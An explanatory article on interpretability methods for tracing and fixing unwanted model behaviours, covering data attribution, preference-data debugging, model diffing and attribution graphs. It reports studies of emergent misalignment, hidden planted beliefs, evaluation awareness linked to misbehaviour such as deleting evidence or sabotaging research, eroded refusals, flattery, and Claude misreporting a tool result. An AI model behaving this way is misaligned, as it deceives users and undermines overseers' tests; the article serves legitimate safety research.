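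Whole documents can also be too coarse a unit for repairs. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead suppressed the most toxic clusters of tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

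Matlin and colleagues also warn that an example's past influence is a poor guide to its future value. A document that taught the model arithmetic may add nothing once the model has learned it. They add that summing the scores of individual documents does not give the effect of the whole group. This matters for their own field because Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes Matlin and Chakraborty adding up such scores to find which kinds of text shaped a model's social reasoning. Retraining would show the group's actual effect, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence? (2026)* reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions this way.

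### Matching examples to an internal direction

A cheaper approach uses activations instead of gradients. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that stand for character traits. To find one, a developer collects responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and responses that do not. The direction is the difference between the average activations:

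*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

The developer can then run the training examples through the model and measure how far each one's activation points along *v*. The model is likely to learn the trait from examples that score high. Because the direction comes from the model before fine-tuning, the developer can flag these examples before training begins. The developer can also use the same direction to steer the model during training so that it learns less of the trait.

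Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends this idea to preference data, where each example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the accepted responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Subtracting the rejected response's activation from the accepted one's therefore gives a rough indication of what the model learns from the pair.

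The researchers applied this to Olmo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request also included an instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words". In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) call this behaviour, which nobody had deliberately trained into the model, distractor-triggered compliance.

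They collected 150 prompts of this kind and averaged the difference between the activations for the new, compliant responses and those for the old refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and this average. For example, if the average is (0.6, 0.8) and a pair's difference is (4, 3), the similarity is (2.4 + 2.4)/5 = 0.96. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses would change it to −0.96.

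In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the labels of the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The dataset's responses came from 20 language models, and removing those from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%.

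### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire had to know about the harmful behaviour before it could build that direction. In June 2026, the company published a method that starts from the preference data and looks for behaviours that nobody has thought of. Goodfire describes the method in *Predictive Data Debugging*, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

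The researchers studied Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 models. They did most of the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning it on Dolci's instruction data. They ran the accepted and rejected responses through this model and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were active. They then combined features that tend to occur together, because an SAE can split one behaviour into many narrow features.

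Next, the researchers grouped pairs whose responses had similar features, ignoring which response was the accepted one. Within each group, a pair scores +1 for a feature that is active only in the accepted response, −1 for a feature that is active only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group contains 100 pairs of responses to dangerous requests presented as fiction. If a refusal feature is active only in the rejected response in 60 pairs and only in the accepted response in 10, its average score is −0.5. If its average over all other pairs is 0.1, the difference is −0.6, and the researchers would predict that training makes the model refuse such requests less often.

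Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because accepted responses may be longer overall and so activate more features. Goodfire's public viewer for the dataset also shows whether each result has the same sign in two halves of the data, which helps rule out noise.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes in features explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (*R*² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (*R*² = 0.58), partly because many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison used prompts from Dolci and measured the predicted and actual changes with the same SAE, so a high *R*² does not show that the features are labelled correctly. Tests of the model's behaviour are better evidence of that.

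Those tests confirmed several unwelcome lessons in the data:

- DPO made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Before it, the model refused to describe an illegal modification to a handgun for a supposed thriller. Afterwards, it tried to help. Some of the responsible pairs rewarded compliance with dangerous requests in fictional settings.
- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more links, and nearly all of them were invented.
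- The model began to flatter users who sent nonsensical theories about physics. Its score on general tests of flattery hardly changed, so those tests would have missed this.
- The model became keen to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

The last example is silly, but it is a strong reason to search the data without a list of suspected faults, because developers probably wouldn't write a test for it.

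Ai2 wrote in September 2026 that the work depended on open data. Ai2 publishes the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of its models, the training recipes and a standard set of capability tests called OLMES. Goodfire could therefore trace the loss of safeguards to particular pairs, change one part of the training and compare the result with Ai2's official models. With only the finished model, the researchers would have had to guess which part of the training was responsible.

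### Testing targeted fixes

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted behaviour. One was to filter out whole examples or only the relevant tokens. Another, reward shaping, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

Here *s* measures how strongly a response shows the behaviour, such as the strength of an SAE feature, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If a response has a reward of 1 and *s* = 0.8, setting *λ* to 0.5 lowers the reward to 0.6. They also tried steering the model during training. Another method they tried, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model can learn to show the behaviour when asked instead of as a general habit. Developers then leave the request out when the model is in use.

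To test this on a behaviour with a known cause, the researchers altered the data for 5% of the prompts so that the accepted responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and the interventions greatly reduced that share.

The results on safeguards are the most useful to developers. Across four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO improved general capabilities but reduced refusals of harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased those refusals without making the models refuse harmless requests. It also kept much of the improvement in capabilities, as measured by OLMES. Reward shaping can push the model further in the desired direction by using a larger penalty, while filtering can only stop the model from learning what is in the bad examples. Inoculation prompting gave no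 consistent improvement here.

Narrower behaviours were harder to change. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold text, the model also used fewer tables and emojis, because the directions they used represented decorative formatting in general. SAE features were more specific but had a weaker effect. For the behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best interventions reduced the invented links, the flattery and the fan fiction on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and it was only partial.

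The fan fiction persisted even after Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching preference pairs. They found a larger group of similar examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of Olmo's training. The preference data may have strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned, in which case the developer would need to fix the earlier data too.

Strengthening a trait can also lower a model's benchmark scores. The researchers used the persona-vector recipe to find a direction for playfulness, then rewarded it during DPO. As they increased the reward, the model became steadily more playful and its OLMES score fell roughly in proportion.

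### Text search and AI readers

Before using any of these methods, a developer could search the data for relevant words or ask a language model to read it. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that text search works well for facts. It works less well when the training example and the behaviour share few words, as with the desert story and the reply about being shut down. The developer also needs to know what to search for, as with the mistranslated prompts that made Claude switch languages.

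An AI reader can recognise a trait in any wording. In Goodfire's work on Olmo 2, the reader, GPT-5-mini, scored how much more toxic each accepted response was than the rejected one. It did better than the activation method when the researchers removed a few examples, but worse when they removed 30,000. It cost about $500, compared with $30 for the activation method once the direction was ready, and $320 for a gradient-based method. But the reader was judging toxicity in general, while the activation method's direction came from the exact behaviour the researchers wanted to remove.

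AI readers did best in Rosser and Lee's test in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method | Bad examples found | Harmful answers after retraining |
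|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| AI reader | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation differences did, but removing the examples it selected helped much less. So the number of bad examples a method finds is an imperfect guide to how much removing the selected examples will help.

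Goodfire argues that an AI reader has to guess what a model will learn from the data, while Goodfire's method measures this through the model's features. The method has an advantage if its measurements differ from the reader's guesses, for instance when a model picks up a pattern that no reader would think important. But the *R*² of 0.9 compares Goodfire's predictions with the trained model, not with an AI reader's predictions, so it does not show how large the advantage is. For a fault that a person can easily describe, such as bad financial advice, an AI reader seems the better place to start.

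Rosser and Lee's main result is a problem for every method. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, then tried to remove seven behaviours the model had gained by filtering the training data. These behaviours included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest was generally no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but filtering did not make the model say it less. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

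Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering reduced refusals, and adding the top-ranked examples to a training set of coding problems brought them back. This fits with Goodfire's work, which traced lost safeguards to particular preference pairs.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours were already present before fine-tuning, as parts of a general assistant character. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of them, which supports this idea. Their experiments used a small sample of the data and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so full training might give different results. Still, any developer can copy their control of removing examples at random. If deleting the suspected examples changes the behaviour no more than deleting the same number at random, the attribution has not found a cause that the developer can remove.

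## What changed inside the model between two versions?

A developer who cannot trace a behaviour to particular training examples can still compare the model before and after training. Programmers similarly review an update to a program by reading only the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits OpenAI's interpretability team with proposing the same approach for neural networks in 2018.

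Fine-tuning can shift nearly all of a model's weights slightly, so a list of changed weights would be of little use. Model diffing compares activations or features instead. Most of these should stay much the same, since fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining and seems mainly to adjust abilities the model already has. Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of the pretrained model it came from. Of one million features, between four and five thousand were found only in the fine-tuned model. A developer looking for what fine-tuning added could therefore start with about 0.5% of the features. They could still miss changes in how the model uses the shared features, a few thousand of which pointed in quite different directions in the two models.

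### Subtracting average activations

The simplest method is to run the same texts through both versions, subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the results:

*δ* = average of (*h*_new − *h*_old)

Suppose the old version's activations on two texts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new version's are (1.2, 0.5) and (−0.2, 1.5). The differences are (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.5), which average to (0, 0.5). The changes specific to each text cancel out, leaving what the new version adds to both.

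Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and one expressed a love of cats after training on lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They then converted the average difference into a list of related words and also used the difference to steer the model.

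Both readings revealed the subject of the training. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the words included "culinary". When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful this was, they gave the readings to an AI agent, which could also send up to five prompts to both versions. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it had the readings but couldn't send prompts. An agent without the readings identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

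### Why artificial test models may be too easy

These traces probably come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the new model's activations that lay along *δ* with the old model's values. The new model then did worse on its fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, two of the three models they tested did better, which suggests that the constant signal had been hurting their performance there.

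Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One part of unrelated text to ten parts of fine-tuning data already made a large difference, and with equal parts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made some of the models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

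Researchers often test interpretation methods on models with planted faults, and they often plant these faults by narrow fine-tuning. A method could do well on such models by detecting a signal from the narrow fine-tuning that would hardly exist in a company's real update. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data while checking that the model still learns the fault.

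*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works better with mixed data and doesn't use activations. It compares logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. At each position in an ordinary text, the developer lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most between the two versions. With 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, this produces 30,000 lists, and the tokens that appear in the most lists are clues to what changed. These tokens can reveal a change that doesn't show in the model's output. For example, the score for "cake" might rise at thousands of positions without ever becoming high enough for the model to write the word.

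This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested mix of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs, but a single pass still found tokens related to at least a third of them, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. On Spanish texts, the method found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so the choice of text affects what a developer finds.

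An auditor without the list of beliefs would still have to work out what "chocolate" meant, but an obvious next step would be to ask the model for some recipes.

### Ranking features, and OpenAI's toxic persona

Features can be more informative than single words. The developer runs an SAE on both versions' activations and ranks its features by how much their average activity rose:

Δᵢ = average *f*ᵢ in the new version − average *f*ᵢ in the old version

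In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this ranking to study what causes emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in a single area, such as health, law or car maintenance. These copies became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

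Wang and colleagues measured the activity of the SAE's 2.1 million features on 44 prompts that tend to elicit bad behaviour, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the responses incoherent. They read the texts that most activated each of the ten.

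The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model give harmful answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models give fewer of them. These interventions, in both directions and on several models, are good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour.

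Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. Mentions of a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for wrong answers.

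A developer monitoring the feature could also have stopped to inspect the data before the misalignment test showed any problem. In mixtures of good and bad examples, the feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the test still read 0%. Visible misalignment began somewhere between 25% and 75% bad examples, depending on the subject.

But the developer would have to know which feature to watch, and Wang and colleagues had chosen this one using prompts that already elicited the behaviour. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading those 100 might have noticed them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, since the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the behaviour was easy to trigger.

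The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After further training on 120 or 200 examples of secure code (the paper gives both figures), the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels. A developer who retrained the model this way would therefore need to test for the original fault as well as the general misbehaviour.

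Some features rise because the fine-tuning data is about medicine or cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) removes these by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good examples on the same subject. If a medical feature rises by 0.5 in both models and a toxic feature rises by 0.3 only in the misaligned one, subtraction leaves 0 for the medical feature and 0.3 for the toxic one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona directions before training any misaligned model, which supports the idea that bad examples strengthen something the model has already learned. Rosser and Lee suspected the same of the behaviours they could not filter out.

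### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on the old version may have no feature for something that only the new version represents. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary of features for both versions. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it to follow features across the layers of a single model, but the same approach can compare two models. If *x* is the old version's activation on a token and *y* is the new version's, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths *f* from both, and rebuilds each activation with its own set of directions:

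*f* = ReLU(*Ux* + *Vy* + *c*)

*x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*

*ŷ* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *b*′

Here *U* and *V* are the encoder's weights, and *b*, *b*′ and *c* are learned offsets. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*e*ᵢ‖)

Feature *i* has the direction *d*ᵢ in the old version and *e*ᵢ in the new one. If *d*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ have similar lengths, both versions use the feature. If *d*ᵢ has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the new version.

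In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features fell neatly into three groups: those found only in the old version, those found only in the new version, and those shared by both. However, Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the features exclusive to one version. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings.

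*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features exist in both versions. The penalty in the loss can make them look exclusive to one. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1, and its direction has a true length of 1 in the new version and 0.4 in the old one. With *λ* = 1, including the feature in the old version's reconstruction adds a penalty of 0.4, while leaving it out adds an error of 0.4² = 0.16. The crosscoder therefore shrinks the old direction to zero, and a developer would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created the feature.

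The loss also doesn't discourage a crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. One feature with a length of 1 in both versions has a penalty of 2*λ*. Two separate features, one for each version, have a penalty of *λ* each, so the total is the same.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and find the multiple *β* of its direction that best fits the old version's activations:

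*β*_old = the value of *β* that minimises Σ ‖*β* *f*ᵢ*e*ᵢ − *x*‖²

They calculate *β*_new the same way from the new version's activations, then divide the earlier value by *β*_new. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is exclusive to the new version, and a ratio near 1 means both versions have it. In the example, the ratio would be 0.4.

Training the crosscoder with BatchTopK also avoids most of the problem. As in some newer SAEs, this limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strength. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the check. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. These included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

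Minder and colleagues then took the BatchTopK features that looked most specific to chat and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half to the pretrained model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few tokens of a response, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the less specific half closed 6%. Over full responses, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as its features did. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations.

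Narrow fine-tuning causes another difficulty. The changes are small and rare, so a crosscoder with room for only a few active features uses them on what the two versions share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the loss:

‖(*y* − *x*) − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so the crosscoder has to use them to explain what changed. This method found a feature connected to the new behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, the method found no exclusive features, which suggests that it does not produce false differences. But such narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, and simple activation differences did about as well.

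A developer can also skip the features and have a language model read both versions' responses and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as an SAE-based method and usually described differences at a more abstract level. Comparing responses this way seems a sensible place to start when the change is visible in them, but it would be less likely to help in a case like the toxic persona at 5% bad data, where the tests still showed nothing.

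### What grew inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used model diffing on a full commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the model early in post-training (the training that follows pretraining) with the finished version. They looked for the features whose activity had grown most on various sets of prompts.

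On tests for misaligned behaviour, several of the ten features whose activity rose the most were related to fakery. One responded to fake or suspicious content, another to fiction and a third to machine-generated text. A feature for discussions of AI safety also became more active. On ordinary documents, feature activity hardly changed. Some of the changes were more reassuring. A feature for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters became less active, as did one for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards by describing misaligned AIs.

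The researchers suspected that the model had become more sensitive to signs of being tested. They checked this with the two versions' logits, exaggerating the difference between them:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

If a token's score rose from 2 to 3 between versions, setting *α* to 1 raises it to 4. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the old version, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often than Sonnet 4.5 itself, and often earlier in the response. The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes told users it would offer them a "reality check". Anthropic took this as a sign that training a model not to flatter people could eventually make it rude.

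Evaluation awareness made Sonnet 4.5's safety results hard to interpret, because its good behaviour might have depended on recognising that it was being tested. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence against itself, but in more than 80% of them its output stated that it was in a test.

The researchers therefore steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had grown. Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as one saying the AI was being tested and one saying it was having a conversation. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to at most 8–9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random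 features at the same strength, which reduced mentions of testing less and caused no misbehaviour.

Awareness of being tested probably explained some of the good behaviour, but not all of it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. In scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing the newer model's awareness of being tested raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

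Other possible explanations are that a direction represents ethical behaviour as well as testing, or that the steering impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic also found that, without any steering, the four features that had grown predicted misbehaviour only weakly. The company found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles.

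The researchers found the feature for fake or suspicious content by comparing the two versions, and it was among the directions with the strongest effects in a separate set of longer conversations. Nanda is therefore only partly right to argue, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the part that worked was the crudest method, subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts. He cites the case as an example of useful interpretability, and agrees that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected.

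Anthropic repeated both the model diffing and the suppression tests on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to its system card. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that by 2026, that model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

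## How does a developer check that an interpretation is right?

Anthropic suppressed the features that had grown in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it could not tell from their labels alone whether they affected the model's behaviour. A label, a heatmap or a description in words only suggests a hypothesis about what the network is doing. To test the hypothesis, the developer uses it to predict what changing a particular part of the network will do. The developer then makes the change and compares the result with the prediction, which is informative only if the prediction could have been wrong.

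A natural language autoencoder (NLA) indicated that Claude planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit" in a couplet. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Hanna and Ameisen test claims of this kind against two conditions. The model must represent the rhyming word before writing it, and changing that representation must affect the word it writes. A developer can check the first condition with a readout, but checking the second requires an intervention.

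Steering from "rabbit" towards "mouse" changed Claude's rhyme about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, though it consistently did in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used a layer already known to matter for planning. These results give the hypothesis some support, but the plan in Opus 4.6 may also depend on other layers or tokens.

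### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, developers remove part of a network to see what depended on it. The simplest version sets the activations to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value for the network, so developers often use the average activation instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes another problem. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations represent the landmark, but also that the text is in English and states a fact. Ablating a layer may remove all of this at once, so developers couldn't tell from a wrong answer which information the layer had supplied.

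Activation patching is more selective. The developer runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one layer's activations with the saved ones. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any change in the answer comes from that difference.

Suppose the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. Patching one layer lowers the difference on the Colosseum prompt from 4 to −2, which is 75% of the 8-point gap between the prompts. Patching another layer lowers it only to 3.5, about 6% of the gap. The developer would then look more closely at the layer with the larger effect, perhaps by patching its neurons one at a time.

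Patching in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, can give a different answer. Suppose two parts of the network each recognise the Colosseum, and either is enough to produce "Rome". Overwriting one in the Colosseum run changes nothing because the other still works, so both look unimportant. Copying either one into the Louvre run produces "Rome", so both look important. If the model instead needs both parts, overwriting either one stops it from producing "Rome", but copying only one into the Louvre run has no effect. Overwriting a part in the Colosseum run tests whether it is necessary, and copying it into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

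Real networks contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which researchers disrupted one part of a model and other parts made up for about 70% of its lost effect. If that part normally adds 2 points to a score, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.6, so a developer could underestimate its importance.

Steering tests whether adding a direction produces the predicted behaviour. Adding any direction strongly enough can disturb a model, so researchers compare the result with what happens when they add random directions. Lee, Liu and colleagues write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that steering with a feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one.

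Researchers also disagree about what a successful patch shows when it changes a direction spread across many neurons. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that such a patch can give a causal role to neurons that have no effect in a normal run, and called the result an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) counters that these effects are practically inevitable and are facts about how networks work. A developer who only wants to control a behaviour may not need to settle this, but it matters more for explaining how the network produces the behaviour without intervention.

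### Attribution graphs

Patching tests parts of a network, but the developer still has to guess how they work together. An attribution graph shows a proposed chain of steps from the prompt to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from the features of cross-layer transcoders. Each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones.

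Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model. The best one for a small 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. So to study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement at every layer by adding the difference between its output and the original's. They also reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. The corrected replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt.

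With these values fixed, the contribution of one feature, *s*, to a later feature, *t*, is a simple product:

contribution = (strength of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

For example, if a feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the input of *t*, and another with a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6, the total input is 0.4. A full graph can have millions of these connections. An algorithm keeps the most influential part, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then group similar features by hand.

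Ameisen and colleagues made such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku solving 36 + 59. One path worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, and others estimated the size of the sum. Together they produced 95. The researchers tested this by reversing the activations of the features for the final 6. As expected from the graph, this suppressed the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports separate paths for the last digit and the size, but not the idea that the model simply adds the remaining digit to itself.

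This kind of test is necessary because the replacement may reach the same output as the original model by different steps. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention and much worse many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest, which makes a prediction easier to confirm. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders can imitate individual layers about as accurately as simplified sets of neurons do, but still change the model's predictions more than those neurons do when they replace all the layers.

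Some graphs explain very little. For a disguised request to write malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were uninterpretable errors, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. For a multiple-choice question whose answer was B, the graph showed only that the model had copied "B" from the prompt, because holding the attention patterns fixed had hidden how the model chose B.

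In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. In a multiple-choice question, they found features for correct answers on the text of option B. When they weakened these features there and strengthened them on another option, the model's answer changed.

### Why Claude reported 491 when its tool returned 492

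Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes misreported surprising results from its tools. In one test, researchers asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said the user couldn't see tool outputs and told the model to report them accurately. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

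According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the first analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user. The NLA descriptions suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and returned to that answer when it wrote its report.

An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. The model attended to both when it wrote the answer, but more strongly to its own earlier calculation.

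The timing of the deception readout also changed how the researchers interpreted it. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception at the token for the misreported answer but not at earlier tokens, and the system card describes deception features that became active after the answer. A language model computes its activation at the token "491" only after choosing that token, so in both cases these representations came too late to cause the choice. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy after writing the answer, rather than planning to deceive. A developer who searched the transcript for deception without checking where it appeared could easily have concluded that the model had planned it.

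This explanation still lacks a direct test. The graph is a hypothesis, and neither the NLA paper nor the system card reports an intervention on the "ends in 91" features. If the explanation is right, suppressing these features should make the model report 492. The lack of earlier references to deception is weaker evidence, because an NLA description leaves out much of what an activation contains. Whatever the cause, the developer has a fault to fix, because the user received a false report of what the tool returned.

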